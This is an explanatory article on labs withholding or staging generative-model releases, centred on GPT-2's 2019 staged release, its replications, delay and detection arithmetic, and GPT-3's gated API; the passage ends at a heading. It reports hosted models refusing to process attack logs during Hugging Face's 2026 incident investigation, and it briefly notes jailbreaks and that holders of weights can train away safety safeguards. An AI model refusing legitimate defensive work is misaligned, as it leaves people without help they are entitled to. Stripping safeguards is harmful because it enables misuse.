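# What happened after labs declared generative models too dangerous to release

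## What it means to withhold or stage a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or video. The chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney both run on such models. Several times since 2019, a developer has finished a generative model but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too dangerous. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic reserved the model for selected technology partners because of its abilities in cybersecurity.

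Withholding a generative model means that its developer has finished it but decided not to release it to the public, citing danger. Staged release is a softer version in which the developer publishes the model in steps, by size, feature or group of users, and looks for harm between steps. Researchers have argued since GPT-2 about whether either practice does any good.

### Weights, downloads and hosted access

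A generative model contains a network of small calculating units, joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, the developer's software feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, until the output is good. This process is expensive. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it can run the model and alter it.

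A developer can sell the use of a model without handing over the file of weights. Under hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers, where the company can filter them, log them and cut off a customer. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or revoke their copies. It also cannot keep its safeguards in place. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a user who has the weights can undo the training with a short extra round of training on other examples. The same freedom is useful to a hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines, or to a researcher who wants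 to look inside the model.

In practice, the distinction between hosted and downloadable models is less clear. Users of hosted models find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. Competitors can also train a cheaper model to imitate a hosted model's answers, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, can spread advanced abilities even from closed models. And a downloadable model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run them. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that who has access depends on resources and ease of use as well as the release decision.

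Labs have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and may not know that the model exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use part of the model now and more of it later | GPT-2 |
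| Hosted access | Type requests into the developer's website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API access | Send requests from other software, sometimes with extra training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on other machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and inspect the training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

The more open a release is, the better outsiders can study and audit the model, and the less the developer can control it. A model can also move along this scale, as GPT-2 did. Whether developers offer hosted access or downloads, they can separately choose to gate the model, meaning restrict it to chosen users. A trusted access programme, for example, gives a restricted model only to vetted users. Gating downloads can fail because a recipient can pass the files on. Staging can fail in a similar way. In 2022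 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion to hosted use first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### How long a delay lasts

Developers who withhold a model usually hope to gain time. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues hoped that a staged release would give researchers time to work on the risks and the public time to get used to doubting what it reads.

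The delay that a developer achieves runs from the date it could have released the model to the date the public could first use it or an equivalent. Four events can end it. The developer may release the model, someone may leak it, someone may replicate it (that is, deliberately rebuild it from its published description), or another developer may independently build an equivalent. Whichever happens first counts:

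delay = earliest of (own release, leak, replication, independent equivalent) − date the developer could have released

If a developer could have published a model on 1 March but waits until 1 December, it withholds the model for nine months. But if two students put a working replica online on 1 July, withholding delays access to the ability by only four months. The other five months don't keep the ability from anyone who can use the replica.

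A model counts as equivalent to a withheld one if it does the feared task about as well. Commey points out that adequacy depends on the task, since a model might substitute for another at finding software flaws but be useless for carrying out a break-in. A withheld model can therefore have several delays before an equivalent appears, one for each danger its developer named.

The starting date is the least certain part because often only the developer knows it, so outsiders use the announcement date instead. That understates the delay if the model was finished months earlier, and overstates it if the company lacked the servers to offer the model anyway.

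### What a delay is worth

A simple formula gives the benefit:

harm averted = misuse per month × months of delay × share of misusers with no adequate substitute

As an invented example, suppose that a public voice generator would be used in 200 frauds a month, that its developer delays release by nine months, and that 60% of the fraudsters have no other tool that would do the job. The other 40% commit the same frauds by other means, so the delay prevents 200 × 9 × 0.6 = 1,080 frauds. If a replica appears after four months, the delay prevents only 480. If a decent rival product is already on sale, so that only 10% of fraudsters lack a substitute, the nine-month delay prevents 180. If all of them have a good substitute, a delay of any length prevents none.

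The quality of existing substitutes matters most in this comparison and is easy to misjudge. Kapoor and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that downloadable image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, even though photo-editing software could already produce them, because the models removed the need for skill. The same paper rated the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, partly because attackers already had tools for it. That rating reflected conditions in 2024, and two years later Anthropic restricted a model over its cybersecurity abilities.

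In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) place people with no substitute for a withheld model in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use what a researcher publishes but not to produce it themselves. A state intelligence agency may be too capable to fall in this zone, while someone who cannot install software is not capable enough until an easy app becomes available. The zone also shrinks over time as people find substitutes. Commey assumes that a well-resourced adversary takes about 1.05 years on average to find one. If the chance of success is constant over time, about half of such adversaries would still lack a substitute after nine months.

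The formula counts a harm as averted even if it is only postponed, as when a fraudster waits nine months and then runs the same scheme. It is also hard to apply to a single catastrophe, such as an engineered disease, because "misuse per month" then has to mean a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and nobody can estimate either well.

It is also open to objection when each developer uses it alone. If each expects a rival to publish soon, each sets the last term near zero and everyone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the rival's likely publication from the decision and have researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Bengio and colleagues similarly worry that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. Both points concern what a developer ought to do, so the rival's release date still has to be included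 when measuring what a past decision achieved.

### What defenders do with the time

Time by itself protects nobody. Someone has to write the patch or build the detector, and people have to install it, before attackers get a substitute. Commey treats this as a race. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and adversaries acquire substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that defenders finish first, within a window of τ years, is

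μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). Defenders then win about 11% of the time with a one-year window, and removing the time limit barely improves their chances. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, they win about 70% of the time with a one-year window. The length of the window matters much less than the defenders' speed relative to the adversaries', though all these rates are illustrative.

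Defenders are often slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that software in critical infrastructure can stay unpatched for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop running or the supplier has gone out of business. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) favours giving defenders a head start but acknowledges that they often adopt new tools later than attackers do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says that restricting an AI capability gets harder as smaller and smaller groups can train advanced models, so society needs ways to block dangerous uses, limit the damage and repair it afterwards.

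Withholding a model can even put defenders at a disadvantage. Commey shows that if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than hospitals and volunteer programmers do, restriction gives the attackers access for longer. A small version of this problem occurred in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in. Commercial hosted models refused to process the attack commands in its records, so the company finished the work with a downloadable model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. A single incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

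Publication can help defence as well as attack. Computer security has long worked on that principle. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits a few weeks for a patch and then tells everyone. Several teams that published text generators after GPT-2 made the same argument, but Shevlane and Dafoe think it applies poorly to AI. Publishing helps defenders only if a fix exists and spreads easily, and software meets both conditions unusually well. By contrast, they cite a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Detectors offer some help, but an attacker can select or train output to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to aid misuse than to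 prevent it.

Their examples were mostly fake text and fake voices. But when a model finds flaws in software, developers can patch them, so the older argument for disclosure regains some force, to the extent that people install the patches.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If withholding a model gained useful time, an equivalent should appear months, not days, after the developer could have released the original. Defenders should have completed some of their work in that interval. Once the public has the equivalent, the feared kind of misuse should rise, mainly among people with few resources of their own. If misuse did not rise after a public release, that would be evidence against the original warning, because there was little misuse to delay.

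Withholding a model might change how other developers behave even if it doesn't delay them. If so, other developers would probably start reviewing models for misuse before publishing, cite the earlier case as a reason, and continue even when it costs them money. Solaiman's timeline shows restricted access becoming more common for language models after GPT-2's staged release. This could reflect a change in norms, or large companies could have closed their models because the models had become worth selling. Whether developers remained cautious when it was unprofitable would help distinguish these explanations.

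The remaining explanation is that withholding mainly served as a signal, an action from which outsiders can infer something about the developer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises the economist Michael Spence's 1973 result on when signals are informative: an employer can infer ability from education only if getting an education is sufficiently harder for less able applicants. By the same logic, withholding shows that a developer is careful only if a careless one would lose more by doing it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has analysed companies' releases of language models as signals, including what a company loses by going back on its word. Commey gives a reason to suspect that a developer can give up little by withholding, since controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development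 Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a developer can fake such a signal and how leading companies might use signals to establish norms, so the signalling and norm-setting explanations can overlap.

If the main effect of withholding a model was to send a signal, we would expect developers to issue prominent warnings with little evidence, restrict models they were not ready to sell, and lift the restrictions when a rival launched a product, regardless of the state of defences. The signal would be more believable if the developer gave up identifiable revenue.

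### The comparison nobody can run

No one can know how much misuse a delay averted, because no one can observe the same months with the model in public hands. If no misuse is recorded during a restriction, the restriction may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or the misusers may have hidden well. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums for misuse of GPT-2 and found little, but acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by states and other skilled groups.

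The inputs to the formula are missing too. Commey lists several unmeasured quantities, including the time that sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't make systematic comparisons with existing tools. Commey does report one measurement, from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute found that on cybersecurity tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. But this measures the time between release dates, and the actual wait is shorter for a group that steals a model and longer for a small firm without the hardware.

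The remaining evidence is indirect. Sometimes one developer withholds a model while another publishes a similar one, which allows a rough comparison. Researchers can also check whether misuse jumps soon after an equivalent model appears, as it should if earlier substitutes were poor. Even a clear jump could have other causes, such as cheaper hardware or the publicity around the warning.

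## GPT-2 in 2019: the staged release and the people who rebuilt the model

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and it can write whole pages by doing this repeatedly. According to the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. As a rough filter for quality, it used only pages whose links on the forum Reddit had earned at least three points. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

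One sample in the announcement began with two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the text as a news report and invented a biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, to investigate. OpenAI had picked the sample by hand. Other output included mistakes such as fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones.

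OpenAI listed four misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It therefore published only a much smaller version of the model, the code for generating text with it and a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

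*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews to reconstruct how OpenAI reached the decision. Staff played with versions of the model during 2018, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport around December or January and realising how good the model had become. In January, Google researchers published a post about a related design and named long, realistic articles as one of its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that they had to speak first to frame the discussion.

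Cameron also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. OpenAI expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted the field to practise restraint before it mattered. This makes the decision harder to judge, because it could have set a useful precedent even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### "Too dangerous to release"

People usually remember the announcement by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI did not use in it. A day later the British newspaper *The Independent* ran an article headlined *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), whose first sentence also attributed the claim to OpenAI. Further down, Cockburn quoted OpenAI's actual words and mentioned that the unicorn story reportedly took ten attempts.

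OpenAI's stated reason was "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", specifically language models "being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that urged the laboratory to publish the weights, attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to media coverage. Mitchell, a computer scientist, called a version of it an "overwrought headline". The description has persisted despite these objections. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile of one of the students who rebuilt the model, says OpenAI warned that sharing the model's workings was too dangerous.

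The press turned OpenAI's tentative guess about cheap, mass-produced text into a firm verdict on one model. The press version had some basis, since a lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse must think it somewhat dangerous. But a year without notable misuse after publication would be much stronger evidence against the headline than against what OpenAI wrote.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's February announcement made the partial release seem permanent. In May the company described its plan as a staged release, in which larger versions would follow if the smaller ones caused no trouble.

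| Parameters | Public release | Share of full size | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | 8% | 0 |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | about 80 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 50% | 187 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | 264 |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles use those numbers.)

OpenAI was considering other groups' progress as early as May, when it released the second size and said that many actors could already train something similar. It had also weighed how easy each size was to use, how strong the demand for good uses was, and any signs of misuse. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model. It planned to release the last version within a few months unless its research partners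 found something alarming or somebody misused the 774-million-parameter version.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Four university groups got early access to the full model, under a licence that barred them from sharing it or using it for other projects. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the output. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, to imitate how a disinformation office might work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

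Cornell researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small last step, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the full model. The scores also imply that the 774-million version, released in August, already had most of the full model's persuasiveness. But rating finished articles didn't measure how many bad drafts someone had to throw away for each good one. That effort matters to a propagandist, and OpenAI had said in May that the largest model made coherent text easier to produce.

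Researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. The resulting models could write synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on these texts, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study established that an extremist group could do this, but it did not find one that had.

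OpenAI built a detector by training a different language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The requirement is so high because most text online comes from people. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human posts, so about five in six accusations are false. If it were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds, about nine in ten accusations would be correct. OpenAI therefore recommended combining the detector with human judgement and information about where a text came from. It also published the detector, knowing that this would help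 anyone who wanted to evade it.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of such use.

OpenAI acknowledged that some misuse may have escaped notice. But the public had the smallest model for all nine months of the staged release and the 774-million-parameter one for the last 77 days. If many people had wanted an easy way to produce passable lies, some of them should have tried these models, and some would probably have been caught. Most likely, few people in 2019 wanted to misuse a text generator that took several tries and some programming skill to use. If so, withholding the largest version prevented little harm, at least in the short run. People did misuse text generators later, when the models were better and easier to use.

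### The people who rebuilt it

Rebuilding a language model requires its code, its data and enough computing power. OpenAI's paper described GPT-2's design, and the raw text was on the public web. Computing power was the expensive part, and Shevlane puts its price at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. That excluded most individuals, but hundreds of laboratories could afford it.

| Model | Builders | Date in 2019 | Largest size | What they published at first |
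|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | late May | similar to full GPT-2 | training code, detectors, smaller generators |
| Leahy's replica | a student in Munich | June | 1.5 billion | code, smaller models |
| OpenGPT-2 | students at Brown University | 22 August | 1.5 billion | full weights, training data |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | August | 8.3 billion | training code |
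| CTRL | Salesforce | September | 1.6 billion | full weights |

Grover was arguably more dangerous than GPT-2. Rowan Zellers and colleagues designed it to write fake news so they could study how to detect it, and finished the project in about two months. They trained it on news articles along with details such as the headline and web address, so an operator could supply a headline and an address and get a matching story. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. Like OpenAI, the team kept the largest generators off the public web, but when researchers emailed to ask for them, Zellers looked up their names on Google and then sent them the models. He thought OpenAI had its priorities backwards. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, because researchers could not prepare a defence against a model they couldn't study. In September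 the team published the largest generator, and pointed out that others had already released similar models.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) wrote that he had never used this kind of model before and that the work took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google supplied the main computing power for free. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

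Two people tried to persuade Leahy not to publish his copy of the model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with Russian disinformation as an example. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, conceded that the model itself would probably do little harm, but worried about the habit Leahy would be encouraging. Some day a laboratory might need time to check a system that really was dangerous, and it would be bad if everyone expected a rival to publish a copy straight away. Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

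His copy, it turned out, didn't work very well. The usual measure of a language model is its perplexity, which reflects how surprised the model is by real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test (or fragments of words, depending on the test) and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* gives these results, which he worked out with OpenAI's help:

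| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had mixed training text into his original evaluation and misread some of the measures. He now doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest one OpenAI had released. The public therefore lost almost nothing when he withheld it, and his decision is weak evidence of what a student with a good copy would have done. He believed the faults were easy to fix, though, and chose not to fix them.

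On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Brown University master's students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter rebuild of GPT-2 that anyone could download. They had no previous experience with language models. They started from Grover's training code, changed the training task to match GPT-2's, and kept most of Grover's settings. To approximate OpenAI's data, they collected pages with more than three upvotes on Reddit. They removed Wikipedia because several tests use it, kept only English text, deleted near-duplicates and dropped very short documents.

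Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to the original's on most tests. Shevlane describes the scores as generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version, which makes OpenGPT-2 a fair equivalent. The students put the cost of training it once at about $50,000. They used $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan considered most of it wasted because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He also thought that someone willing to skip the experiments and train for more than a month could have done it for under $10,000.

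Zellers's team, which built Grover, is hard to classify as either cooperating with OpenAI or defecting. It withheld its largest generators in May but also published the training code that two newcomers used to end OpenAI's restriction three months later. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that in 2023 other developers were still downloading the students' training data close to 500,000 times a month. AVID (2023), a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, lists the replication as a separate case because someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

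In September researchers at Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum, for example. This weakened the argument, made by critics of OpenAI, that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to a propagandist. The researchers discussed the ethics at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. They argued that publication helps other scientists check the work and gives defenders the tools they need, and that voluntary restraint by scientists could not control misuse.

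### Google's free computing

Leahy and the Brown students both relied on Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lent researchers the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, for free. The Grover and CTRL teams also thanked Google's chip team for help.

Google had first lent Leahy chips with too little memory for the full model, and he had practically given up. When the programme's staff asked about his progress, he said he would have needed a much larger machine, and they offered him one. He estimated that the computing he used was worth around $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen's application through the programme's website was unsuccessful, so they found somebody at their university who knew the person in charge. Google agreed to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power.

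Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's generosity was marketing. Programmers had to write the training code for a large model for particular chips, and for a while it was much easier to train something like GPT-2 on Google's TPUs than on the graphics chips of its competitor NVIDIA. Every published replica was an advertisement for TPUs, and anyone who built on it would probably rent Google's machines. NVIDIA responded in August with Megatron-LM, a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the code for training it on NVIDIA chips. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could have used that code.

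NVIDIA did not release the Megatron weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity after OpenAI's warning. The company lost little by withholding them, since the code would help sell its chips and the weights would not, as another OpenAI employee pointed out. Google was similarly divided. Its cloud staff equipped people who were copying GPT-2, but in January 2020 its researchers declined to publish the weights of their own chatbot, citing safety and bias.

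### How long the delay lasted

The public could first download an equivalent of the full GPT-2 on 22 August 2019, 189 days after the announcement. OpenAI released its own model 264 days after the announcement. For the 75 days in between, it was withholding a model that anyone could replace with a slightly worse one. In November, OpenAI said that others had released larger models since August, but that it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the existence of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

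Both counts start from the announcement, but the real delay was a month or two longer if the model Cameron was trying out around December was close to final. The end date also depended partly on luck. If Leahy's copy had been as good as he first believed and he had kept to his plan, the delay would have ended on 1 July, after 137 days. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full model.

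A capable organisation could train its own model instead of waiting for OpenAI to release GPT-2. Zellers's team took about two months from start to finish, so a government agency that began work in February could plausibly have had its own model by the spring. OpenAI mainly delayed people who could run a published model but couldn't train one or borrow $50,000 of computing.

### Why OpenAI needed everyone else

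Anyone who rebuilt and released the model could end the restriction, so OpenAI depended on the cooperation of people it had no authority over. Shevlane argues that AI research in 2019 was badly organised for this kind of cooperation. At one large conference in 2020, researchers from nearly 500 organisations presented just over 1,000 papers. More than half of the papers came purely from universities, where nobody can easily order a professor not to publish. Researchers also build careers on publications, and a fashionable topic attracts more papers. When OpenAI warned that GPT-2 was risky, it gave researchers a new question to write about, namely how risky the model really was.

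Gradual progress also makes it hard for a laboratory to say which model is the first dangerous one. On WikiText-103, a standard test, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48. One researcher joked on Twitter that 0.8 points had apparently made the difference between safe and dangerous. That was a bit unfair, since GPT-2's long, coherent passages were new and perplexity doesn't measure them well. But calling a model newly dangerous also amounts to claiming a scientific breakthrough, so many researchers heard the warning as a bid for credit, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

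OpenAI got more cooperation than the sceptics expected. Hugging Face, then building a chatbot, trained its own version and announced in May that it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, limited its release to a 345-million-parameter model out of respect for its colleagues, though it said it considered the risk of fake news exaggerated. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for work on detection and did not publish it. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter language model but did not release the weights, which Cameron attributed to concern about the risks of generated text.

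Shevlane thinks that companies could cooperate more easily because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff, who tend to worry. Cameron said that OpenAI had drawn enough attention to harm to change how the press received new models, and that companies noticed. This is some evidence that the announcement changed behaviour, though it is harder to judge by how much. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company also felt indebted to OpenAI for the work it had borrowed, and expected the full release soon anyway. Few of these companies seem to have given up much by waiting.

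None of the Grover, Brown or Salesforce teams discussed their release plans with OpenAI's policy staff beforehand. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's developers but got no reply. OpenAI had at least talked with Leahy, who emailed it when he announced his copy. It might not have persuaded the Brown students, but it missed the chance to try. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, which seems about right, since several large companies followed it even though two students were able to break it.

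### Did withholding slow down the defence?

Cohen also argued, in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said large language models were the best tools available for recognising text that the same models had written. If he was right, OpenAI had made detectors harder to build, while anyone determined to misuse GPT-2 could train a copy.

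The same article quoted Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member. He called the staged release "a useful experiment" and said that, by getting researchers to argue about publication, it had shown how many subtle things they need to get right when their work could be misused. That is a reason to value the episode, but it doesn't answer Cohen, because the field could have learned a great deal about publication norms and still have lost six months of work on detection.

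OpenAI's own results partly support Cohen. OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate and more robust when it trained them on the output of larger models, so people working on detection did need output from the full GPT-2. But OpenAI had already published such output in May, when it released about 250,000 samples for each size and setting, including the withheld sizes. It also built its detector on RoBERTa, a model that anyone could use. A student could therefore get quite far in recognising ordinary GPT-2 text without the full model's weights.

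Cohen's point is stronger for fine-tuned models. Serious misusers would probably fine-tune GPT-2 for their own purpose, as the Middlebury researchers did, and OpenAI found that this made the output harder to detect. To prepare for that, researchers have to fine-tune the model themselves, which requires the weights. Before August, only OpenAI and its partners had the weights of the full GPT-2. Everyone else had to use smaller versions or ask Zellers for Grover. Two of the four partner groups studied how to detect fine-tuned output. The University of Texas at Austin made it the subject of its study, and the Middlebury researchers tested detectors on the propaganda from their own models. OpenAI could have let more researchers do this work by admitting more groups, although every extra copy would have made a leak more likely.

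Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, said in MIT Technology Review that the staged release achieved little for GPT-2, because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. Clark defended it on similar grounds, arguing that researchers who expect to build far more powerful systems need examples of how to handle them, and that somebody has to create the first one. Companies and conferences did write rules on publication in the following years.

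### What it costs to retrain GPT-2

The price that kept most people from rebuilding GPT-2 has since fallen sharply, though many accounts quote a figure for the wrong size of the model. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published instructions for training a GPT-2 model in 90 minutes for about $20, on one rented server with eight graphics processors. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, specifies that this was the smallest version, which OpenAI released on the first day. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, then put the cost of a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20, which is easy to mistake for the price of the model that OpenAI withheld.

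The computing needed to train a model grows approximately with its number of parameters times the amount of training text, which allows a rough cost estimate for the full GPT-2. It has about 12.6 times as many parameters as the smallest version, so training it on the 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Karpathy used would cost about $250 at the same prices. A larger model needs more text to train well, and using 12.6 times as much would raise the cost to roughly $3,200. For a 350-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the same method gives $1,700, fairly close to Karpathy's own estimate of about $2,000. Even the higher figure for GPT-2 is about a fifteenth of the cost the Brown students reported in 2019.

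Those are prices from 2024, and hardware has improved since. In *GPT-2 124M Reproduction*, an undated log, a hobbyist describes training the smallest version of GPT-2 in about seven hours on two gaming graphics cards. Hardly anyone would now need to retrain GPT-2 to get a text generator of that quality, because much larger models are openly available to download, as Willison noted in 2024.

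## Text models behind company interfaces from 2020, and how generated text was misused

In May 2020, six months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time, OpenAI did not release the weights. On 11 June, it began selling access through an API (application programming interface), which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's continuation.

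OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3. The first was that the revenue would pay for its research. It also said that most outsiders could not afford to run such large models themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused GPT-3. OpenAI had no product to protect when it withheld GPT-2. Selling access to GPT-3 was both cautious and profitable, so the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

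Developers had to apply to join OpenAI's private test of GPT-3, then pass a review before launching a product. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how the developer would handle misuse and how open-ended it was. They worried most about tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. A developer could make such a tool safer by capping the length of the output, restricting the topics or having a person check the results. OpenAI also promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

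OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and said its progress with safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). The safeguards by then included a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI still prohibited campaign material, and it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

Developers in supported countries could sign up freely 525 days after the API opened. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI had also held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, apparently in part to slow wide access. Counting those months, the general public waited almost 22 months. But tens of thousands of developers had access earlier, so OpenAI was choosing its users more than withholding the model.

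### Volunteers and Meta build their own

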